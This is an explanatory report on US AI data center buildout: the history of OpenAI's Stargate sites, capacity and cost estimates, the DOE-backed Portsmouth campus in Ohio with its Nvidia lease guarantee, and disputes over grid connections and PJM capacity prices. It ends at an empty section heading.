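# US AI compute infrastructure: Stargate, data center energy and the Genesis Mission

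## What Stargate promised in January 2025 and what has been built

Compute is the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Since January 2025, US companies and the federal government have tried to build far more of it, along with the power plants and transmission lines to power it. The best-known effort is Stargate, the name OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, now gives to most of the data centers it uses or plans to use. As part of the same expansion, the government has opened federal land to data centers. The expansion has also led to public computing programs for scientists and a dispute over who pays for the data centers' electricity.

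### Why developers want compute, and how they measure it

Training a large AI model occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and answering users' requests then occupies chips for as long as people use the model. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI argues for buying more compute because it makes better models, which attract more use and bring in revenue to pay for still more compute. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the rival developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to bigger machines) has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers need chips to try out new methods.

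Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that run specialized AI chips and share a hardware owner or operator. The chips sit in racks with ordinary processors and networking gear. The site also has a substation, sometimes a power plant, and rows of outdoor chillers, which remove the heat that nearly all of the chips' electricity turns into. The chillers are hard to hide, so Epoch AI can estimate a site's capacity from satellite images of them.

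The industry states the size of a data center in watts. A large one now runs to a gigawatt (GW), which is one billion watts or 1,000 megawatts (MW). The figure can refer to IT power, which is what the computers alone can draw, or to facility power, which adds cooling and everything else. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by about 1.2 for the most efficient operators and by 1.4 for most others. Companies often quote a figure without saying which they mean, so two reports on the same site can differ by 40% and both be right. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

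The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings with about 50,000 Nvidia chips each, or about 400,000 in total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) takes the per-building figure from Crusoe, the company that built the site. The planned facility power is 1.2 GW, or about 3 kW per chip, of which roughly 2 kW goes to the computers and most of the rest to cooling. Running at full load all year, the site would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours. San Diego, which averages about 800 MW, uses two thirds as much.

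### The announcement of 21 January 2025

President Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House the day after his inauguration, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of Oracle, a software and cloud company. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in US data centers for OpenAI, including $100 billion "immediately". The first equity would come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. The partners gave no figure in gigawatts and were still finalizing their agreements with one another.

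The federal government did not fund Stargate, but Trump hosted the announcement and, as Fortune (2025) reported, promised executive orders to make sure the new data centers would have enough energy. Crews had already begun clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, for what Data Center Dynamics identified as an Oracle project on a site leased from Crusoe. *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas* traces the idea to March 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer together.

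Elon Musk, who ran OpenAI's competitor xAI and was then advising Trump, objected on X almost immediately that the partners "don't actually have the money". He wrote that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, which Altman denied. Others shared his doubt about the funding. The technology writer Ed Zitron pointed out that OpenAI had lost $5 billion in 2024 and asked how it would survive after paying its share of Stargate. Outsiders could not check whether the partners had the money, because the partners had not published a breakdown of who would pay what.

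### From a joint venture to leased capacity

Six months later, the new company had not completed a deal for a single data center and OpenAI was scaling back its near-term plans, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Oracle to develop 4.5 more gigawatts* (2025).

The capacity came instead through an agreement between OpenAI and Oracle alone. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced the deal on 22 July 2025, for 4.5 GW beyond Abilene. Developers such as Crusoe construct the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle for the computing. Oracle had already told investors that an unnamed customer would bring in $30 billion a year from 2028, and ITPro's *Turns out OpenAI is the customer* identified that customer. By September, OpenAI (2025) valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over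 five years, which averages more than twice the annual figure Oracle had given.

In the same July post, OpenAI redefined Stargate as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included work with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. After that, capacity could count as Stargate even if the joint venture wasn't involved.

SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, admitted in August 2025 that the project had run into problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). At an event in Abilene on 23 September, the partners named new sites in Shackelford County and Milam County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and Lordstown, Ohio. They also announced a fifth site in the Midwest, later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. OpenAI put total planned capacity at nearly 7 GW and investment at more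 than $400 billion. A campus in Saline Township, near Detroit, raised those totals to over 8 GW and $450 billion, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025).

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information offered an explanation for the change of approach, which The Decoder summarizes in *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. Three people involved told The Information that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI had then tried to build its own data centers, but lenders would not back a company with heavy losses and an unproven business, so it went back to Oracle and SoftBank and dealt with each separately. Oracle and OpenAI share any cost overruns and savings. In Milam County, OpenAI signs the lease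 and controls the design, while SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, develops and owns the site.

All three companies declined to comment, so the account of the quarrel relies on unnamed sources. According to Epoch AI, either Oracle or SoftBank owns the chips at every site, which is consistent with the outcome those sources described. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, describes the reliance on partners as a choice that protects the company's balance sheet, which could be true even if the sources are right about the quarrel.

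Plans to lease capacity can fall through, as one did at Abilene in March 2026. Oracle and OpenAI had planned to add 600 MW next to the eight buildings, but gave up after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect", but its rebuttal, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), concerned the main campus and the 4.5 GW agreement. A Bloomberg reporter then confirmed that the agreement stood and that the expansion was off. Later that month Microsoft took over the adjoining project, O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. It will have two buildings and a power plant, about 900 MW in all according to w.media's *Microsoft to add 900 MW to AI campus in Abilene, Texas* (2026).

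### What stands at the sites

The Abilene site is in use but behind schedule. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there, and Oracle says a second model, "Astra-6", was also trained there. In a September 2025 fact sheet, Oracle (2025) scheduled all eight buildings to be ready by mid-2026. Epoch AI counts one building in operation in September 2025, two by that December and four by late May 2026. On 10 September 2026, Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors that six of the eight, with 618 MW, had been handed over to the customer.

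Epoch AI's newest entry, dated 1 November 2026, lists all eight buildings as running, with 824 MW of IT power and about a million H100-equivalents. Nobody has confirmed that the last two are running. Epoch AI assumed that they would take as long to fit out as an earlier building had, and this kind of inference has failed at Abilene before. The original version of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on 17 April, put the site at 0.6 GW of facility power because four buildings looked finished from above. Satellite images can show a roof and chillers, but not whether the racks are switched on. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to 0.3 GW. Oracle was still saying "nearly complete" on 20 November, which suggests that the 824 MW figure was somewhat early.

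Even at that figure, Epoch AI ranks Abilene third among the world's AI data centers, behind Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, and Musk's Colossus 2. Oracle had said Abilene would be the largest.

The other sites are at different stages of construction, according to Epoch AI. In Shackelford County, three of the ten buildings had steel frames in April 2026 (*OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*). Satellite images from June show structural work on the main halls in New Mexico but no finished roofs (*OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*). The first building in Milam County was getting its roof in March (*OpenAI Stargate Milam*), and two in Port Washington were about half roofed in July (*OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*). The latest image of the Saline Township site, from March, shows groundwork (*OpenAI Stargate Michigan*). The table gives IT power except where marked, and the costs are Epoch AI's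 estimates.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Planned (MW) | Operating (MW) | Expected completion | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 824 estimated; 618 confirmed | November 2026 (estimate) | $31.2bn |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | 1,400 | 0 | November 2028 | $53.0bn |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 | 0 | End of 2028 | $66.3bn |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | 857 | 0 | End of 2028 | $32.5bn |
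| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | 902 | 0 | End of 2028 | $34.2bn |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | 988 | 0 | End of 2028 | $37.4bn |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Under 300 (facility power) | 0 (April 2026) | Unknown | No estimate |

Excluding Lordstown, the plans total about 6.7 GW of IT power. Abilene supplies 12% of that, or 9% using the confirmed figure. Lordstown has most clearly fallen short of its plan. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the site was on track to operate in 2026, but in April 2026 Epoch AI found some cleared land there and no large data center under construction. The site is mainly a factory for AI servers, and Lordstown has since banned future data centers.

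Shackelford's first building could start operating before August 2027, the date Epoch AI expects. Oracle announced in November 2026 that racks of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would arrive in the data halls within weeks. The racks still need to be installed and tested after the handover, which explains part of the gap between the two dates, but the gap is large enough that one of them is probably wrong.

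Most of this depends on Oracle's ability to pay. Zitron argues in *How OpenAI Kills Oracle*, published in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, that Oracle and its financiers carry the debt for every Stargate site, while OpenAI, the customer, may never be able to pay its bill. "Every" is an overstatement, since SoftBank has a part in Milam County and Lordstown, but the risk is concentrated in Oracle, which owns the chips at five of the seven sites. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reported Oracle's statement that it has all the money it needs to fulfill the contract. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. Its funding addresses whether it can build the sites, but not whether OpenAI can pay for them.

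OpenAI again plans to develop a site itself. In July 2026, *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (OpenAI, 2026) announced Project Camellia, a campus near Savannah, Georgia. OpenAI is contracting with Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. ConstructConnect (2026) called it the first known case in the US of OpenAI moving at scale from leasing to building. In the announcement, OpenAI describes the project as entirely privately funded but lists financing among the things it has yet to work out. *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI, took over OpenAI's compute and data center units in October.

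### The 10 GW goal and the price of a gigawatt

On 29 April 2026 OpenAI said it had surpassed its goal of 10 GW in the United States three years early. A week before, Oracle had reported 200 MW at Abilene, the only Stargate campus then running.

Both statements can be true, because the goal counts capacity as secured once OpenAI has contracted for it, whether or not anyone has built it. The wording of the goal has also changed. In January 2025 the partners promised to invest $500 billion and didn't mention gigawatts. In July OpenAI restated this as a commitment "to invest $500 billion into 10 gigawatts". By September it was describing "securing" the full amount by the end of 2025, a deadline that The Information says it missed with Oracle and SoftBank. By April 2026 the commitment had become "securing 10GW" by 2029, with no dollar figure.

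Counting this way is defensible because contracts have to come before buildings, and at Abilene sixteen months passed between the first land clearing and the first working building. OpenAI also rents running capacity from other cloud companies, so Abilene understates what it has in use. The claim is plausible, since the seven sites total over 9 GW of facility power and OpenAI reported adding more than 3 GW of capacity in the 90 days before its announcement. But OpenAI did not list the contracts or specify whether it was counting IT or facility power, so outsiders cannot check the total. Secured capacity can also grow very fast before anything is built. In August 2026 OpenAI leased the planned PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, a 10 GW project whose first 800 MW is due in 2028, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

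The spending promise is harder to test. Spending $500 billion on 10 GW works out to $50 billion per gigawatt, while OpenAI's running totals in autumn 2025 implied about $56 billion. Epoch AI's estimates are lower. It puts Shackelford at $53.0 billion for 1.4 GW of IT power, which is $37.9 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $26.5 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At those rates, 10 GW would cost roughly $265 billion to $380 billion.

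The other five sites with estimates also come to about $37.9 billion, so Epoch AI is applying one standard rate to all of them, and their agreement is no evidence that the rate is right. OpenAI's total may include things that Epoch AI leaves out, such as power plants or replacement chips, but OpenAI has not itemized it. Published prices for the Georgia campus show how much the total depends on what is included. County leaders value the campus at $20 billion, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026), and TechRadar gives $30 billion. Both figures are under $10 billion per gigawatt, so they almost certainly leave out the chips.

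Stargate was supposed to spend $100 billion immediately. Epoch AI estimates the cost of all eight buildings at Abilene, including chips, at $31.2 billion. Additional money has gone into the half-built sites, but there is no public total. Musk's objection was largely right about the joint venture, which never hired anyone, according to The Information. It was less accurate about the construction, because Oracle found money that the joint venture did not.

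## Federal land and permits for data centers, and the Portsmouth site in Ohio

OpenAI's largest lease is for a campus in southern Ohio, partly on US Department of Energy (DOE) land. DOE owns the national laboratories and the Cold War plants that made material for nuclear weapons. Since April 2025, it has been looking for land at these sites where private companies could build AI data centers.

### Why developers might want federal land

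A gigawatt-scale campus needs hundreds of acres and a very large grid connection, and some of DOE's old industrial sites have both. The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, near Piketon in Pike County, Ohio, used enormous amounts of electricity to enrich uranium. Its high-voltage lines can still deliver up to 4,860 MW, according to Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. That is about four times what OpenAI's Abilene campus will draw. But leasing federal land is a federal decision, which can require an environmental review that a wholly private project might avoid.

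Under a lease, DOE keeps the land and the developer pays for what is built on it. DOE first publishes a request for proposals, then picks a company to negotiate with, and signs only if the talks succeed and the project gets its approvals. According to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025), the developer must build, run and eventually decommission the project, and arrange its own connection with the utility. DOE judges proposals on technical readiness, finances and plans for getting permits.

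### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It required DOE and the Defense Department to find at least three sites each and lease them through competitions. Developers had to pay all the costs and bring enough new clean power to match their data centers' consumption. Nuclear, geothermal, wind and solar power qualified, but gas plants qualified only if they captured their carbon dioxide. Biden wanted the data centers running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

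President Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order covers data centers that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI, along with the power plants, pipelines and transmission lines that serve them. A project can qualify through its electrical load, a commitment of at least $500 million, or because officials consider it important to national security, and it does not have to be on federal land. Trump dropped the clean-power condition and favored sources that can run on demand, including gas, coal and nuclear. The gas plants now planned at Portsmouth would not have met Biden's condition unless they captured their carbon emissions.

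Much of Trump's order concerns the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that requires agencies to study the effects of major decisions before making them. The order calls for more "categorical exclusions", types of project that can skip the detailed study. It also creates a presumption that federal funding doesn't trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. Other provisions steer large projects into FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal reviews and publishes a timetable for them, and direct the Environmental Protection Agency to streamline its permitting.

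In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency announced plans to let builders start on the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have an air permit. The Army Corps of Engineers, which rules on construction in streams and wetlands, named data centers among the developments that can use a general permit for the loss of up to half an acre of these waters. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, a bill that would narrow environmental reviews and limit lawsuits over them.

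Developers still need state permits. Ohio's Power Siting Board must approve large power plants and transmission lines, but it has no authority over the data centers themselves, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). Developers also need a state certification for damage to streams and wetlands, and air permits for their turbines.

### The four sites DOE chose

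The Department of Energy (DOE) named 16 candidate sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. In July it picked four of them to offer to private developers, on the grounds that they could host power plants as well as data centers. In September it issued requests for proposals for three of the four. The table shows the October 2025 status of every site except Savannah River.

| Site | Land on offer | Proposals due | Latest step |
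|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres | 7 November 2025 | Request for proposals issued |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Two areas, one beside the national laboratory | 1 December 2025 | Request for proposals issued |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Not yet specified | Not yet set | Request for proposals still to come |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres in ten tracts | 5 December 2025 | Developer chosen for lease talks, July 2026 |

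On 20 July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum for a data center project at Savannah River. NNSA (2026) describes a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, which would start with gas and move to nuclear power later. Amentum's partner is DC BLOX, a digital infrastructure company, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project*. NNSA said the selection was not a final lease award. Amentum still has to agree terms and get through permitting and security evaluations, so the 1 GW is not yet secured.

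### How Portsmouth moved ahead

Portsmouth was on the list of 16 but not among the four. It moved ahead because of a trade deal with Japan, which had pledged up to $550 billion for projects in the United States in return for a 15% cap on most tariffs. On 17 February 2026 the Commerce Department named a $33 billion gas plant near Portsmouth as one of the first three projects. Power Magazine found that local officials did not know where the plant would go. PJM, the regional grid operator, hadn't heard of it before the announcement.

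In March, DOE announced that the old enrichment plant would become a campus with a 10 GW data center and up to 10 GW of new generation, 9.2 GW of it from gas. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports funding of $33.3 billion from Japan for the gas plants and $4.2 billion for transmission. The developer is SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary that is also building OpenAI's data center in Milam County, Texas.

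Nobody has published how much of the campus will stand on federal land, and accounts differ. The Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) places the data center on leased land at the department's site. In its *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, SB Energy places it on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land and requests no help with DOE permits. OpenAI (2026) describes a mixture of private land and cleaned-up land under DOE's control. The federal permitting dashboard currently covers two data center buildings, both on the private land. The project still needs a federal environmental review, because construction on the private land would affect streams and wetlands and so requires an Army Corps permit.

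OpenAI joined the project in August 2026 with a 20-year lease on 8,024 MW of IT power at the site, which SB Energy now calls the PORTS-Pike campus. The 10 GW figure is the facility power, about 1.25 times the IT power, which is a normal ratio for an efficient site. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. The first 800 MW should arrive in 2028, largely over the utility AEP's existing lines. The rest, at least nine tenths of the campus, needs new power plants and transmission, and OpenAI expects construction to last until 2032.

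Very little of this exists yet. Satellite images from late October and early November 2026 show cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations (Cape Fear Advisors, *Route 23, Ohio*, 2026). The Siting Board scheduled a public hearing for 27 October on the main transmission project, a 765-kilovolt line of about 51 miles to the Gavin substation (Salley, *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line*, 2026). The parties filed a settlement a week later.

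### Who will own the gas plants

The Commerce Department first described SB Energy as the operator of the gas project. But when SB Energy filed to go public in September 2026, it told investors that it did not expect to own or operate the plants. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) quotes the filing and reports that the US government will own them.

SB Energy's amended filing of 19 November, as quoted and summarized by Cape Fear Advisors, is more specific. A company held jointly by the US Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state lender, would own the plants, and a SoftBank affiliate separate from SB Energy would run them. This is only a plan, since SB Energy also states in the filing that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between it and any government body on the plants' funding,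 construction, ownership or operation.

Under the trade deal, the United States controls the company that holds each project, and Japan provides the money, mostly as loans. The two countries split the cash flow equally until Japan has recovered its principal and interest. After that, the United States takes 90%.

SB Energy wrote in its federal permitting notice that the Commerce Department had already awarded the Japanese money for the plants. It tells investors only that the plants are "expected to be funded", from commitments that depend on politics and budgets. The statement to investors is safer to rely on because they can sue if it is misleading.

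Permits for the plants are at an early stage as well. Portsmouth Gas DevCo has applied to build 1.77 GW, with state hearings on 10 December and 6 January. In mid-November a second plant, of 5 GW, was still at the pre-application stage, and a third, of about 3.5 GW, appeared only in a grid filing. The three add up to more than 9.2 GW, and SB Energy has not explained how they relate to its program. The pipeline to supply them had no application on file. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that the developer plans to start building the first plant in early 2027 and produce first power in the third quarter of 2028. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to give up some of its reservations for power equipment, although SB Energy says it still has access to the turbines it needs.

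### What Nvidia guarantees

SB Energy has to borrow against 20 years of rent from OpenAI, a company without a long credit history. Nvidia has therefore agreed to guarantee parts of the lease and power payments for the first 4.25 GW, as well as a minimum value for the site (the land, power supply and building shells). The guarantee does not cover the chips. Nvidia's total payments cannot exceed $105 billion, and it will pay only if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, or fails to make payments it owes.

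If that happens, SB Energy would look for another tenant or a buyer, and Nvidia would make up the shortfall. For example, if a building's guaranteed value were $10 billion and the new lease were worth $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $4 billion. Nvidia could also take over the lease itself. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays, but a claim on an insolvent company may not be worth much.

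SB Energy and its lenders still bear several other risks. The guarantee takes effect for each building when it enters service, between 2028 and 2030, so it doesn't cover unfinished buildings. It also shrinks over the 20 years. OpenAI can end its leases if SB Energy misses certain milestones, and Nvidia would presumably owe nothing in that case, since ending a lease for that reason is neither insolvency nor a missed payment. The remaining 3.78 GW has no guarantee so far. Nvidia has an option to guarantee it too, and if it declines, OpenAI must find another guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026).

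Nvidia's interest in the deal is selling chips. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that filling the first 4.25 GW once would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, and OpenAI would replace the chips several times over 20 years. A single round of sales would bring in more revenue, though not necessarily more profit, than the most Nvidia could have to pay out.

### Objections, and the developers' answers

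Gearino (2026) reported in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more potential pitfalls than promise in the gas project. Opposition in Ohio goes beyond this site. Days before DOE's March announcement, rural residents filed a petition for a vote on a state constitutional amendment banning very large data centers.

DOE is still decommissioning the Portsmouth plant, and people nearby have reason to be wary of it. In 2019 the local school district closed a middle school in Piketon after monitoring found traces of enriched uranium and neptunium, at levels DOE said were far too low to threaten health. OpenAI says the DOE land in the project has already been remediated, but it is unclear whether the remaining cleanup can keep pace with a construction schedule that runs to 2032.

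**Air pollution.** A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 9.2 GW running all year would emit about 32 million tonnes, along with nitrogen oxides that affect local air. JBIC decided to fund the plants before the documents for an environmental review existed. JBIC's *Interim Environmental Examination Report* (2026) puts the project in the bank's most sensitive category. According to the attached questionnaire, the turbines' exact location was not final and no permit applications were ready. JBIC says it will do the review later and expects "appropriate measures" on air quality. OpenAI's published commitments to the county cover water, jobs and electricity costs, but not emissions.

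**Water and wetlands.** The campus would affect 14 streams and 18 wetlands, according to Salley's *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (2026). In July the Ohio EPA found the permit application incomplete and asked for more information, including about endangered species and alternatives. In response to broader concerns about water, OpenAI says the site will use a closed-loop cooling system. Once the system is filled, the company says, the site will need about as much water as an office building with the same number of people.

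**Financial risk.** SB Energy began as a solar developer and has never operated a data center. It lost $3.2 billion on $139 million of sales in the first half of 2026, and warns investors that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI". It was counting on raising money through a stock market listing, but is considering a delay until December or next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

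Investors also worry that Nvidia is paying to create demand for its own products. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reports that Nvidia considered a guarantee of about $250 billion before settling on $105 billion. Nvidia is also buying shares in SB Energy, whose buildings will hold only Nvidia chips. Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, saying that OpenAI will pay the rent and that other customers could take over the site if OpenAI left. That is a good answer if only OpenAI fails, but a weaker one if demand for AI computing falls generally, because the possible replacement tenants would then be in trouble too.

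In draft terms from November, Pike County (2026) proposes to exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years in return for $1.5 billion in payments to schools and other local bodies. That total assumes SB Energy finishes all 17 planned buildings. Once the agreement is signed, the company would owe $120 million of it by September 2029 whatever happens, and the other $1.38 billion would depend on how many buildings it finishes.

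## Where the electricity comes from and who pays for it

Most of the PORTS-Pike campus needs new power plants and transmission lines before it can run. Developers elsewhere face the same problem, and regulators have to decide how much of the cost other electricity customers should pay.

### How much electricity data centers use

US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, according to the newest estimate from DOE's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). Most of that went to ordinary computing. EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, attributes 15–25% of data centers' current electricity use to AI, which would be about 1% of the national total.

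Smith and colleagues expect data centers to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. They multiply expected chip shipments by the power each device draws, then add cooling. The largest uncertainty is how much of their capacity the servers that answer users' requests will use. If those servers run at 30% of capacity instead of 20%, and draw more power when idle, the total rises to 782 TWh. If companies install 15% fewer AI chips, it falls to 578 TWh.

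EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* gives a similar range, 9% to 17%, but bases it on data centers that are operating, under construction or announced. Its projections are about 60% higher than EPRI's 2024 projections, mainly because developers have announced and started many more projects. This method can overestimate demand if developers cancel projects. The International Energy Agency's early 2025 forecast of about 430 TWh used a method similar to Berkeley Lab's but assumed fewer chips.

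The percentages also depend on how much electricity everyone else uses. Berkeley Lab uses an industry forecast in which other electricity use grows 24% by 2030. If other use stayed flat, the same 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total.

### Connecting to the grid

A developer first applies to the local utility, which works with the regional grid operator to study whether existing lines and substations can carry the new load on the busiest days of the year. If they can't, engineers list the necessary upgrades and the developer waits for them. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that between 2022 and 2024 the wait in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven.

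Some data center requests for power are speculative, since a developer can ask several utilities to serve the same project. AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, stopped taking data center requests in 2023. In 2025 it introduced rules that require customers to pay for most of the power they reserve, and its queue then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW.

A new customer normally pays for equipment that serves it alone, such as its own substation. The cost of upgrades to the shared network usually goes into the transmission rates that all customers pay. If the data center never opens, or uses less power than planned, the other customers still pay for lines they didn't need.

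On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, to consider national rules for customers with loads above 20 MW. Wright's proposals, which FERC put out for comment, would make these customers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Customers willing to cut their use when the grid is short of power could get a faster study, perhaps within 60 days.

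The direction raised a dispute over whether FERC or the states had authority. Federal law gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and leaves retail sales, local distribution and the siting of power plants to the states. Data centers buy power at retail, so states had long overseen their connections. Wright argued that connecting a very large customer to interstate lines is like connecting a power plant, which FERC already regulates, and that it directly affects wholesale prices.

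In June 2026 FERC addressed much of this argument, but instead of writing a national rule, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their procedures for loads of 50 MW or more. Wilson and Li (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, explain in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that FERC claimed exclusive authority over transmission service for these loads, the studies, and the cost of network upgrades. FERC suggested studies of 60 to 90 days and agreements that require large customers to commit money toward upgrades even if their projects fail. Wilson and Li think separate orders will survive state challenges better than a single rule would, but they expect little immediate benefit for data centers.

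PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, DC, wanted authority to curtail electricity to new large customers that did not bring matching generation. On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That is much longer than 60 to 90 days, though the review would also cover the power plants.

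### Capacity auctions and household bills

PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, separately from what it pays for the electricity they produce. It estimates the peak for a future year, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every plant it accepts gets the same price per megawatt per day. Electricity suppliers pay according to their customers' share of peak demand and pass the cost on.

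In July 2026, the price for the year starting in June 2028 was $325 per megawatt-day, or $118,625 per megawatt per year. At that price, a 1 GW data center would owe roughly $119 million a year, and a household drawing 3 kW at the peak would owe about $356. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, the household would have owed about $32.

| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per MW-day | Price × 365 | PJM's estimate of the price without the cap |
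|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 in most areas | $98,521 | No such cap |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $120,147 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $121,706 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $118,625 | $554.72 |

OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* describes the simulations behind the last column. PJM and its states' governors agreed on the temporary cap, which protects customers now but weakens the incentive to build new capacity. The July auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to PJM (2026), and attracted only about 525 MW of new capacity. Utility Dive reports that PJM is preparing a separate backstop auction.

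Data centers pay for their own capacity, but their demand also raises the price for everyone else. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the results of the three auctions before July's with data center load removed. It attributed $23.1 billion, or 49%, of the $47.2 billion total to existing and expected data centers. The calculation holds the supply of power plants fixed, so it attributes all of the added cost to data centers even though plant closures and slow construction contributed to the shortage.

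NRDC's *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load* puts the July auction's cost to homes and businesses at $16.4 billion. That overstates what they will pay at the auction price, because some suppliers own power plants or bought capacity in advance, as POWER Magazine explains. Bills also change by much less than the capacity price. When the price rose 22%, from $269.92 to $329.17, PJM (2025) expected some customers' bills to rise by 1.5–5%.

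### Whether households subsidize data centers

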